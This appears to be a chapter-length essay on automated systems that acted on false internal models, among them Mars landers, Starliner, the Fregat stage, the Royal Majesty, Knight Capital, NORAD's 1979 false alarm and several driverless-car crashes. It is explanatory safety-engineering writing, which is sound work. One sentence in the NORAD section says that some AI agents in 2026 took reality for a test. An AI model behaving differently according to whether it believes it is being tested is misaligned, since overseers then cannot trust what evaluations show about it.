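A false reading can do harm long after the sensor has recovered. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was due to touch down on 3 December 1999 but was never heard from again. It sent no data during its descent, so investigators could identify only a probable cause for its loss. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, concluded that the software had most likely shut down the engines too early. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board's chairman, Casani (2000), called the evidence compelling but said that other causes remained possible.

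Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But the legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt usually produced a false contact signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. The engineers knew about this and meant the software to ignore it.

The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. If two readings in a row showed contact, it recorded a touchdown for that leg, but it could not act on the record until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres. At that point it tested the sensors. Any sensor that still showed contact so far above the ground had to be faulty, and the software would ignore it.

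By then, about a minute had passed since the legs unfolded, and the sensors correctly showed no contact and passed the test. But the false touchdown recorded at 1,500 metres was still in memory. The software combined that record with the correct finding that the sensors were healthy, and cut the engines. The lander would have fallen the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, about nine times the intended speed.

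A single line of code that cleared the record on each pass would have prevented this, and engineers on the next Mars lander had already added it. JPL's reviewers traced the omission to a sentence in the system requirements, which said that the software should not use the sensor data until the lander had descended to 12 metres, a figure later changed to 40. The document the programmers worked from did not include that sentence, so they didn't build the protection and nobody tested for it. When engineers later unfolded a similar lander's legs in simulated Martian conditions, both trials produced a false signal long enough to stop the engines.

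Before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists had listed early shutdown as a danger, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing convinced them that it would not happen.

### Schiaparelli, upside down and underground

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander sent data, so investigators could trace its error through each calculation. It entered the atmosphere of Mars on 19 October 2016. As its parachute opened, the craft swung faster than its gyroscopes could measure, and the sensor unit flagged that it had reached its limit. The agency's inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), explains what the software did next.

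The software treated the craft as turning at the maximum measurable rate for as long as the flag stayed up. The engineers believed that the flag lasted 15 milliseconds. At roughly 150 degrees per second, that would add an error of about 2 degrees. But the flag stayed up far longer while the craft swung back and forth, and the calculated orientation ended up about 165 degrees off. By the software's calculation, the lander was almost upside down, although it was soon hanging steadily beneath its parachute.

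The radar then switched on and correctly measured the distance to the ground. To turn that distance into an altitude, the software had to allow for the direction in which the craft was pointing. In simplified form,

altitude = distance × cos(tilt)

When a craft points straight down, its tilt is 0, the cosine of the tilt is 1, and altitude equals distance. At a tilt of 165 degrees the cosine is about −0.97, so a radar distance of 3.7 km becomes an altitude of about −3.6 km. The software accepted this value, which placed the lander more than three kilometres underground.

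The software's consistency check worked, detecting a mismatch for more than five seconds between the radar and the estimate based on the gyroscopes and accelerometers. But the designers had considered only one explanation for such a mismatch, a fault in the radar. They had also recognised that the craft could not land without radar, so after a time limit the software used the radar anyway. In the inquiry's words, the software "was instructed to mix inconsistent information", in this case a correct distance and a false orientation.

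The negative altitude met every condition for being about to land, so Schiaparelli released its parachute and fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that it then switched on its instruments for use on the ground. It was still about 3.7 km up, and it hit the surface at around 150 metres per second.

The inquiry found no fault in the gyroscopes. The simulations used to design the landing left out the way a parachute pulses as it opens at supersonic speed, so they predicted gentler swinging. NASA later ran a more detailed model, and in many cases the swinging exceeded the sensor's limit. Smith's objection to simulated attacks also applies to these simulations.

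Schiaparelli also shows that a literal-minded system can detect an error in its model and still act on the error. The software detected that two parts of its model could not both be right, but it acted on the wrong one because its designers had never treated the orientation as something that might be false.

### The altimeter that was right

Hakuto-R, a lunar lander built by the Tokyo company ispace, crashed because its software rejected data from a working sensor. The lander began its final descent from an altitude of about 100 km on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. It calculated its altitude from an inertial unit, which tracks a craft's motion, and compared the result with measurements from a laser rangefinder. ispace executives said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that the two altitudes agreed at first.

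On its way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. The laser correctly measured a sharp increase in the distance to the surface. The altitude estimate from the inertial unit did not change to match, because an inertial unit cannot detect the ground. The gap between the two was larger than the software allowed, so the software classified the laser as faulty and ignored its measurements from then on, according to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023).

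The lander carried out the rest of its landing almost perfectly. When its estimated altitude reached zero, it was upright and had slowed to less than one metre per second, but its real altitude was about 5 km. (The crater rim accounts for some 3 km of the error, and neither ispace nor SpaceNews explains the rest.) At that speed it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground. It kept descending gently until its fuel ran out, then fell and hit the Moon at over 100 metres per second.

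Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, said the rejection rule was a deliberate choice "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The aim was sensible, and the same kind of rule could have saved the Turkish airliner, but this one relied on an assumption about the terrain. The original landing site was on a plain with few craters. After the main design review in February 2021, ispace moved the site to Atlas to get more value from the mission. The code stayed the same, as it had in the case of the speed allowance in Lufthansa's manual, and the later simulations did not adequately include the ground along the new route.

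### What could have corrected them

In every case, the vehicle carried information that contradicted the false part of its model.

| Case | What the system treated as true | What was true | Evidence aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | The nose was dangerously high | The aircraft was not near a stall | The other vane |
| Turkish 1951 | Height was −8 feet | Height was about 1,950 feet | The right altimeter, and the left one's earlier readings |
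| Mars Polar Lander (probable) | A leg had touched the ground | The lander was 40 metres up | The radar, and the leg sensors' current readings |
| Schiaparelli | The craft was upside down and underground | It was upright, about 3.7 km up | Radar echoes from the ground |
| Hakuto-R | The lander was at the surface | It was about 5 km up | The laser rangefinder |

These cases call for opposite rules about whether to trust the sensor or the prediction. Rejecting any sudden jump in a reading would have caught the faulty altimeter at Amsterdam and the broken vane in Ethiopia, but the same rule caused Hakuto-R to crash. It would probably have missed the Lion Air vane, which was wrong by about the same amount throughout the flight and so never made a suspicious jump.

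The software could instead have checked how a reading changed after the jump. The Turkish altimeter stayed at −8 feet while the aircraft descended. Once Hakuto-R was past the cliff, distances from a working rangefinder would have kept shrinking in step with the lander's motion, which would have been good evidence that the ground had changed and the instrument was not at fault. But the Lion Air vane would have passed this test too, because its reading rose and fell with the real angle while staying about 21 degrees too high. That error could be found only by comparing the reading with data from another source.

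A system can detect some errors without a second sensor. Schiaparelli's calculated altitude went from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. A lander can't have a negative altitude or change altitude that quickly, and the inquiry recommended checking for both problems. It also pointed out that the craft could not have been upside down, because it was receiving radar echoes from the ground. In principle, a similar check could have caught the error in Hakuto-R's estimate, since a lander that has reached the surface cannot keep descending.

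Finding the contradiction helps only if the machine can then do something safe. A 737 can switch MCAS off and leave the flying to its pilots, but a descending lander has to keep estimating its altitude from whatever data it has. The Schiaparelli inquiry thought the lander might still have landed safely after the gyroscope error if its software had used the radar measurements to work out which way was down.

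## When a machine is wrong about the time, the place or the stage of its task

A machine can act on a false model even when all its sensors are working, because part of the model comes from stored values. These include the time a mission began, the position where a voyage started, the meaning of a setting, and whether incoming data are live or part of a test. Unlike a sensor reading, which the next reading usually replaces almost at once, a stored value stays until something changes it, and meanwhile the machine uses it to interpret every new reading.

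A mission clock is a simple example. It calculates

elapsed time = current time − starting time

If a clock is set an hour wrong at the start, it stays an hour wrong for the whole mission, however accurately it runs. A lander can correct a bad initial altitude with new altimeter readings, but a clock's later ticks carry no information about when it should have started. Finding the error requires comparing the clock with an outside event that happens at a known time.

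### Starliner's clock

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first test flight, in December 2019, had no crew. An Atlas V rocket released the capsule just short of orbit, and Starliner then had to carry out a few manoeuvres, which its software timed by the mission clock.

Starliner set its clock from the rocket's. According to NASA, the rocket sets the correct time for liftoff when the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, begins. An error in Starliner's code made the capsule copy the rocket's time before the terminal count, so its clock was already wrong on the launch pad.

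The mistake did no harm until the capsule separated from the rocket. The software then acted as if the capsule were at a different point in the mission and did not carry out the right manoeuvres. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that the clock error kept the guidance software from calculating the burn that should have taken the capsule into orbit. According to Aerospace America, the thrusters fired at the wrong time and used so much fuel that Starliner could not reach the station. An intermittent radio fault also made it harder for ground controllers to command the capsule.

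The capsule's separation from its rocket was good evidence that the clock was wrong. Separation happens once, minutes after liftoff, so a clock showing any other time at that moment must be wrong. Starliner's software had both the clock time and the information that the capsule had separated, but apparently didn't compare them.

After the clock failed, Boeing and NASA checked the code for the rest of the flight. They found another error, in the sequence for discarding the service module, and corrected it in time. Their joint review later listed 61 actions for the two software errors. These included end-to-end tests with simulators close enough to the real craft to expose such faults, since a test that starts with the clock already set can't reveal a mistake in setting it.

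### A new launch site for the Fregat

On 28 November 2017 a Soyuz rocket carrying 19 satellites took off from Vostochny, a new spaceport in Russia's far east. The rocket's Fregat upper stage, which had its own engine and guidance computer, was supposed to deliver the satellites to their orbits, but none of them got there. The official inquiry, summarised in Glavkosmos' *Soyuz-2.1b Failure Investigation Commission Outputs* (2017), found that the Soyuz had worked normally and attributed the failure to a hidden flaw in an algorithm.

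The flaw concerned how the Soyuz and the Fregat returned to a zero roll angle after liftoff. According to Spaceflight101's *Previously Undetected Software Bug Potential Cause for Soyuz/Fregat Failure*, each vehicle measured its own angle and took the shortest route back to zero. At other launch sites both angles were below 180 degrees, so both vehicles turned back the way they had come. At Vostochny the Soyuz was at 174 degrees and turned back, but the Fregat was at about 184, so its shortest route was to continue for another 176 degrees and complete the circle. This left the gyroscope platform that the Fregat used to measure its orientation in the right position, but the flight computer recorded the platform's angle as 360 degrees instead of 0.

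A platform at 360 degrees points the same way as one at 0, but a program that subtracts one angle from another to decide how far to turn gets different results for the two. According to Seradata's *Soyuz rocket launch goes wrong*, the Fregat began a turn of 358 degrees when it could have reached the same position by turning 2 degrees the other way. Its engine fired during the turn and pushed it in the wrong direction, and it never reached orbital speed. The main satellite alone was insured for about $44 million.

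The false value caused the damage within minutes of liftoff, but the assumption behind it was much older. Engineers had tested the procedure before the Fregat's first flight in 2000, and a Russian official quoted in Interfax's *Nov 28 accident after launch from Vostochny* said that 62 launches since then had not revealed the flaw. Those launches could not have revealed it, because they had all used sites where the two angles stayed on the same side of 180 degrees. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of space, complained that the inquiry had still not explained how such a mistake could happen.

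### The Royal Majesty

A cruise ship moves slowly enough for a false position to last for more than a day. The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. As NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) recounts, its GPS receiver lost the satellite signal at 12:52, after the antenna cable came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, an old method of navigation that starts from a known position and adds up the ship's movements:

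position now = last known position + (speed × time) in the direction steered

The receiver's last known position was right, but its calculation of the ship's later positions left out the wind and the current. A wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship sideways by about half a nautical mile an hour.

The receiver did give some signs of the change. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen. It also marked its data as invalid and closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The officers testified that they had not noticed the letters on the screen.

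The autopilot came from another company, STN Atlas, whose engineers assumed that a device labelled as a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions and would leave the position blank if it had none. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had designed it to keep sending positions under the GPS label in that case, marked "invalid". The NTSB (1997) noted in a letter with its safety recommendations that the autopilot's program did not use that mark. During construction, STN Atlas had heard that Loran-C, a land-based radio system, would back up the GPS, but nobody had mentioned dead reckoning.

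To catch a bad position, the autopilot calculated its own by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's differed from it by more than 200 metres. While the receiver was using satellites, this check compared a satellite position with a dead-reckoned one. After 12:52, both positions came from dead reckoning with the ship's speed and heading. Each time they agreed, the autopilot also restarted its own calculation from the receiver's position. The ship could therefore have drifted any distance without setting off the alarm.

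The same check had worked during earlier GPS trouble. When interference made the reported position jump, the alarm usually sounded and the map on the radar screen jumped too. This time the receiver began estimating from the last good position, so the error grew slowly, without a jump. A second alarm, for leaving the planned route, also relied on the false position. The autopilot steered to keep that position on the route, which took the real ship off the route.

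A radar target then seemed to confirm the false position. The radar display used that position to place its map of the route. On the evening of 10 June the chief officer detected a target where the map showed the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes, at about the time he expected it. Glare from the setting sun prevented him from seeing the object itself. It was probably a buoy marking Nantucket Shoals, about 15 miles from the one he was looking for.

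Other equipment aboard could have exposed the mistake. The Loran-C receiver showed the correct position when the crew checked it after the accident, but the autopilot accepted only one position source at a time and could not compare the two. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them only a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with how far the ship had drifted by then. A printer at the back of the bridge had been recording courses of 197 and 0 degrees almost without interruption while the ship steered about 336.

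The depth alarm might also have saved the ship, but it was set wrongly too. The crew normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, and turned it to zero in harbour to stop constant alarms. Investigators found it still at zero. In the hour before running aground, the Royal Majesty crossed shoals shallow enough to have set off the alarm at its normal setting.

The ship ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 on 10 June, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was and more than 33 hours after the signal failed. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost business cost about $7 million. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. Those signs included lights and discoloured water that lookouts had reported.

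### Orders that Knight Capital had already filled

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, traces the loss to code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's automated router took in a customer's order, known as the parent, and sent smaller child orders to stock exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had counted the shares as the exchanges filled these child orders. In outline, its rule was to

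send another child order while shares filled < shares wanted

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg could still send orders but no longer had the count that would have stopped it.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The flag activated the new function on those seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

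When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending child orders and kept sending them after the exchanges had filled the parent orders. This would have been correct if the parent orders had still had shares left to buy or sell. The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions (shares sold that it didn't own) of about $3.15 billion in others.

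Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to the router. Unmatched trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

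The technicians trying to stop the orders then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

### A test taken for a Soviet attack

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because a trading desk mistook test data for live data. The desk had used the data in a weekend disaster drill and was still generating price quotes from them on Monday morning. The firm added a check of the test data to its drill procedure but did not look for the same weakness in other systems.

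On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, wrongly showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

According to many accounts, including Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which presents declassified documents, calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. It says that software for testing the computers was simulating an attack, and that the simulation reached the regular display for reasons nobody could explain. After about four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left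 open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

However the simulated attack data reached NORAD's computers, the computers handled them as they should have handled a real attack. Their model was wrong only about whether this was an exercise. Looking more closely at the simulated missiles would not necessarily have revealed the error, since a good test resembles the event it prepares people for. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo that the staff could not immediately identify the attack as spurious. The memo is in *NORAD False Alarm*, a file that Odom (1979), a White House military adviser, passed on.

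At least ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without the president aboard. Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning, according to Forden. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown instead wrote in his memo that commanders activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and ordered no increased alert for nuclear forces. He had an obvious reason to be reassuring, but he was writing to the president in secret, within days of the event.

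Officers found the contradiction quickly because some of their information bypassed NORAD's computers. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, report that warning satellites and certain radars sent their data directly to four command posts. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working and detected nothing. According to Brown, officials noticed such discrepancies within a minute and dismissed the attack in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

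Brown took the episode as evidence that human judgement could limit the harm from computer errors. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been in crisis. His objection is sound, because a real test could have made the independent sensors appear to support the false display.

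NORAD spent $16 million moving its software testing to a separate site, but a test could still look like a warning. To check its communication lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980 a faulty chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD then gave the test message its own format, so a single wrong digit was much less likely to make a test look like an attack. In 2026 some AI agents made the opposite mistake and took reality for a test.

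### How soon the evidence arrived

In each of these cases, a system misinterpreted input that was in a valid form. Starliner copied a time from the rocket before the rocket had set it correctly. The Royal Majesty's autopilot accepted a dead-reckoned position labeled as GPS, and Knight's eighth server responded to a flag whose meaning had changed everywhere else. Checking that each value had the right type and was within a plausible range would not have helped much, since even the Fregat's 360 degrees was a legitimate angle.

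These cases differed greatly in how soon evidence of the mistake appeared. On the open sea, a ship several miles off course meets much the same water as one on its route, so the Royal Majesty could travel for a day before buoys, lights and shoals showed its true position. Starliner's error became evident at separation, when there was little time left to respond. The Fregat's engine firing revealed the error and ruined the mission at the same moment.

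At Knight, the evidence arrived continuously from the first completed orders onward, but the router had no access to it. NORAD's officers received evidence just as quickly and could use it, and the display could not launch anything without them.

How much time there is to correct an error also depends on how fast the harm grows. The Royal Majesty drifted by about half a mile an hour, so an accurate comparison with the Loran-C receiver at almost any time on the last afternoon would have caught the error in time. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its technicians looked for the cause.

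## When the situation fits none of the machine's categories

Starliner's clock had the wrong time and the Royal Majesty's autopilot had the wrong position, but both machines' models could have represented the correct values. A driverless car may meet something its model can't represent, such as a person walking across a road where the design allows only for traffic. If the software sorts everything it detects into a fixed list of categories, it must put the unexpected thing into one of them too, and the car responds as that category requires.

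### What the list leaves out

Under the closed-world assumption, a system treats whatever is not represented in its data as absent. Airline booking systems work this way. If the database contains no flight from Oslo to Lima on Tuesday, the customer learns that there isn't one. The rule is:

if the system cannot establish P, it concludes that P is false

When a system has no record of something, it can assume the thing doesn't exist or leave the question open. Assuming it doesn't exist is safe for an airline, which knows all its own flights, but nobody has a complete list of what is on a street. If a car's planning software relies on a list of tracked pedestrians and the list is empty, it treats the road as free of pedestrians, even though the list would also be empty if the tracking software had lost somebody.

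Designers can't avoid the difficulty by listing every fact, because they would then face the frame problem, which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. In its original form, a program that reasons in logic about its own actions needs statements of what each action leaves unchanged. Painting a table doesn't move it, for example. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, there could be 100,000 such statements, nearly all of them trivial. Researchers later found compact ways to write them. Philosophers took up the broader question of how a system can pick out the facts that matter to its task without first examining all the others.

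Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, applies this to statistics and machine learning. He states that a language model generated the article's prose. He argues that if an analyst leaves out a factor, the prediction's margin of error does not widen to allow for it, because the factor "does not appear at all". He concludes that no system can check its own choice of categories from the inside. That seems too strong, because the data from a fatal crash in Arizona contained a fairly plain sign that the categories did not fit.

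### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg at night as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, about 115 metres from the nearest crossing. The car, a Volvo, had an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB investigators used the car's data to establish how the software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
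|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

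The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its category. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object in the category "other" and treated it as stationary.

Whenever the category changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. One position gives no speed or direction, so after most changes the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. If the category then lasted long enough for another reading, the software assumed she had the goal assigned to that category and predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car instead of crossing the road.

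The car therefore kept to about 44 mph, which would have been reasonable if it had been passing a stationary object or a cyclist in the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer to the right of the woman, which would have worked if she had been standing still, but she was walking from left to right. At 1.2 seconds, the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. By the end of the pause, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften a collision. It began to slow gradually and hit her at about 39 mph.

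The software had a category for pedestrians, but it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing a road outside a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Uber knew that people sometimes crossed mid-block. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing this way, and its training prepared operators for it.

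The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to prevent possible radar interference.

The changes of category showed that at least some of the classifications were false, since a car does not turn into a bicycle. By 2.7 seconds before impact, the category had changed several times and Uber's car was still about 50 metres away. By the NTSB's figures, the hardest braking Uber allowed would have stopped it in about 42 metres, even with the limit on how quickly the braking could build up.

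### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, the driverless-car subsidiary of General Motors, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. She had stopped in a crosswalk because oncoming traffic blocked her way, and a Nissan driven by a human hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash sequence from the published version of a technical review that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, cautions that the review is heavily redacted and probably shows Cruise in the best possible light.

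The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. About a second after the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car lost track of her except for brief intervals, and it soon began to accelerate gently. An attentive driver who had seen the first collision would have assumed that she was still close by, but the car's software, having lost track of her, acted as though she had gone. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and Exponent calculated that it could have avoided her by braking at that moment.

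The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which led the car to pull over, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) explains. The software also did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph.

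Pulling over makes sense after a side impact, when a stationary car would block traffic. Engineers call the intended result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the industry standard requires only a stable stop, not the lowest available risk. Exponent found no hardware or software fault. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs without classifying them. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving.

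Two of the car's responses reduced the harm, and neither depended on identifying her. It braked just before the impact because something was in the road, and Cruise had designed it to treat an unidentified obstacle as a possible person. Later, the software detected that a wheel was slipping and stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

### Waymo's buses, floods and closed lanes

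American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, driverless cars from Waymo, an Alphabet company, slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them while the signals were still on.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The software classed school buses as "priority vehicles", which the car should avoid impeding. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Afterwards, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way, and the car moved on. Moving would have been appropriate if the bus had been trying to leave, but it was picking up or dropping off children. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations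 and no collisions.

Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November and said it believed they now did better than human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told the regulator about five more incidents that month, after the company said it had changed the software.

Another Austin incident, on 12 January 2026, also had a human cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

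In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into whether the 2025 update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

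On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect in Waymo's cars as slowing without stopping on faster roads.

Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that they entered construction zones in the Phoenix area six times over two days in April, and that seven of them drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco on 18 May. One passenger said his car reached 70 mph in the closed lane. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards.

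On 16 June, Waymo began installing software to detect and avoid freeway construction zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), an unofficial copy of the recall data. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately holding back freeway traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving elsewhere too.

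### What the incidents say about overall safety

A list of failures doesn't show how often they happen. NHTSA recorded in October 2025 that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. The 12 school-bus citations came within about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles, which is about one citation per 1.2 million miles.

That figure is crude because many violations never lead to a citation, and most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus. A fair comparison with human drivers would count violations per stopped bus encountered, but the recall filing doesn't include the number of encounters.

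Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a company figure that Rivers repeats. The figure could be right even if every incident above happened as described, because none of Waymo's reported school-bus or closed-lane incidents involved a collision that would count towards a crash rate. A low crash rate is strong evidence about ordinary driving but much weaker evidence about situations that make up a tiny share of the miles, such as a lane full of road workers.

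Deaths are too rare to show quickly how a self-driving fleet compares with human drivers. On American roads, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet covering two million miles a week would need about a year to reach the distance at which human drivers would be expected to cause one death. A single crash like the one in Tempe is therefore a poor measure of a company's death rate, but it can show exactly how a design fails.

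### Would more categories help?

Adding the missing category sometimes solves the problem. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software so that it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's category changed. Uber told investigators that the revised system would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

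That estimate covers all of Uber's changes, so it doesn't show how much the new pedestrian goal contributed. Keeping an object's earlier positions is the more general fix because it helps with any moving object, including kinds nobody anticipated. Under the old design, extra categories could have made things worse by giving the software more chances to reclassify an object and lose its history.

Waymo's record is less encouraging. Its cars kept entering closed lanes after the company had begun installing software to detect construction zones, though the update may have prevented other incursions. In the school bus and flood cases, the software had already detected what mattered, but the car still responded wrongly.

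The school-bus failure came from a conflict between two rules that applied to the same vehicle, one to stay stopped for a loading bus and the other not to impede a priority vehicle. Each new category can bring a rule that conflicts with the existing ones. With *n* categories there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, so going from 20 categories to 40 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780. Few of these pairs will matter, but somebody has to work out which ones do, which is another instance of the frame problem.

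In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) similarly criticise attempts to give machines common sense by storing enormous numbers of everyday facts. They argue that common sense means using such knowledge at the right moment, particularly when something unusual interrupts a routine. Today's AI models have far more everyday knowledge than the systems Brachman and Levesque criticised, but the distinction between having knowledge and using it still applies to a car that detects floodwater and drives into it.

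### The case for a cautious default

No list of categories will be complete, so designers also have to choose what the machine does when none of them fits. Uber's software treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path, while Cruise's treated an unidentified obstacle as a possible person and braked.

The argument for Cruise's choice is about unequal costs. Let *p* be the probability that the unknown object is a person, *H* the harm of driving on if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping if it isn't. Stopping is better when

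*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a harmful collision would be 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of such a collision is above about 1 in 10,000. The software can apply this rule without identifying the object, as long as it doesn't treat unidentified objects as harmless.

However, a car that brakes hard on a freeway for a plastic bag may cause a crash behind it, so Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, even though its one-second pause was a poor solution. Easing off early is often a better default than braking late, because it does little harm if the object turns out not to be a hazard.

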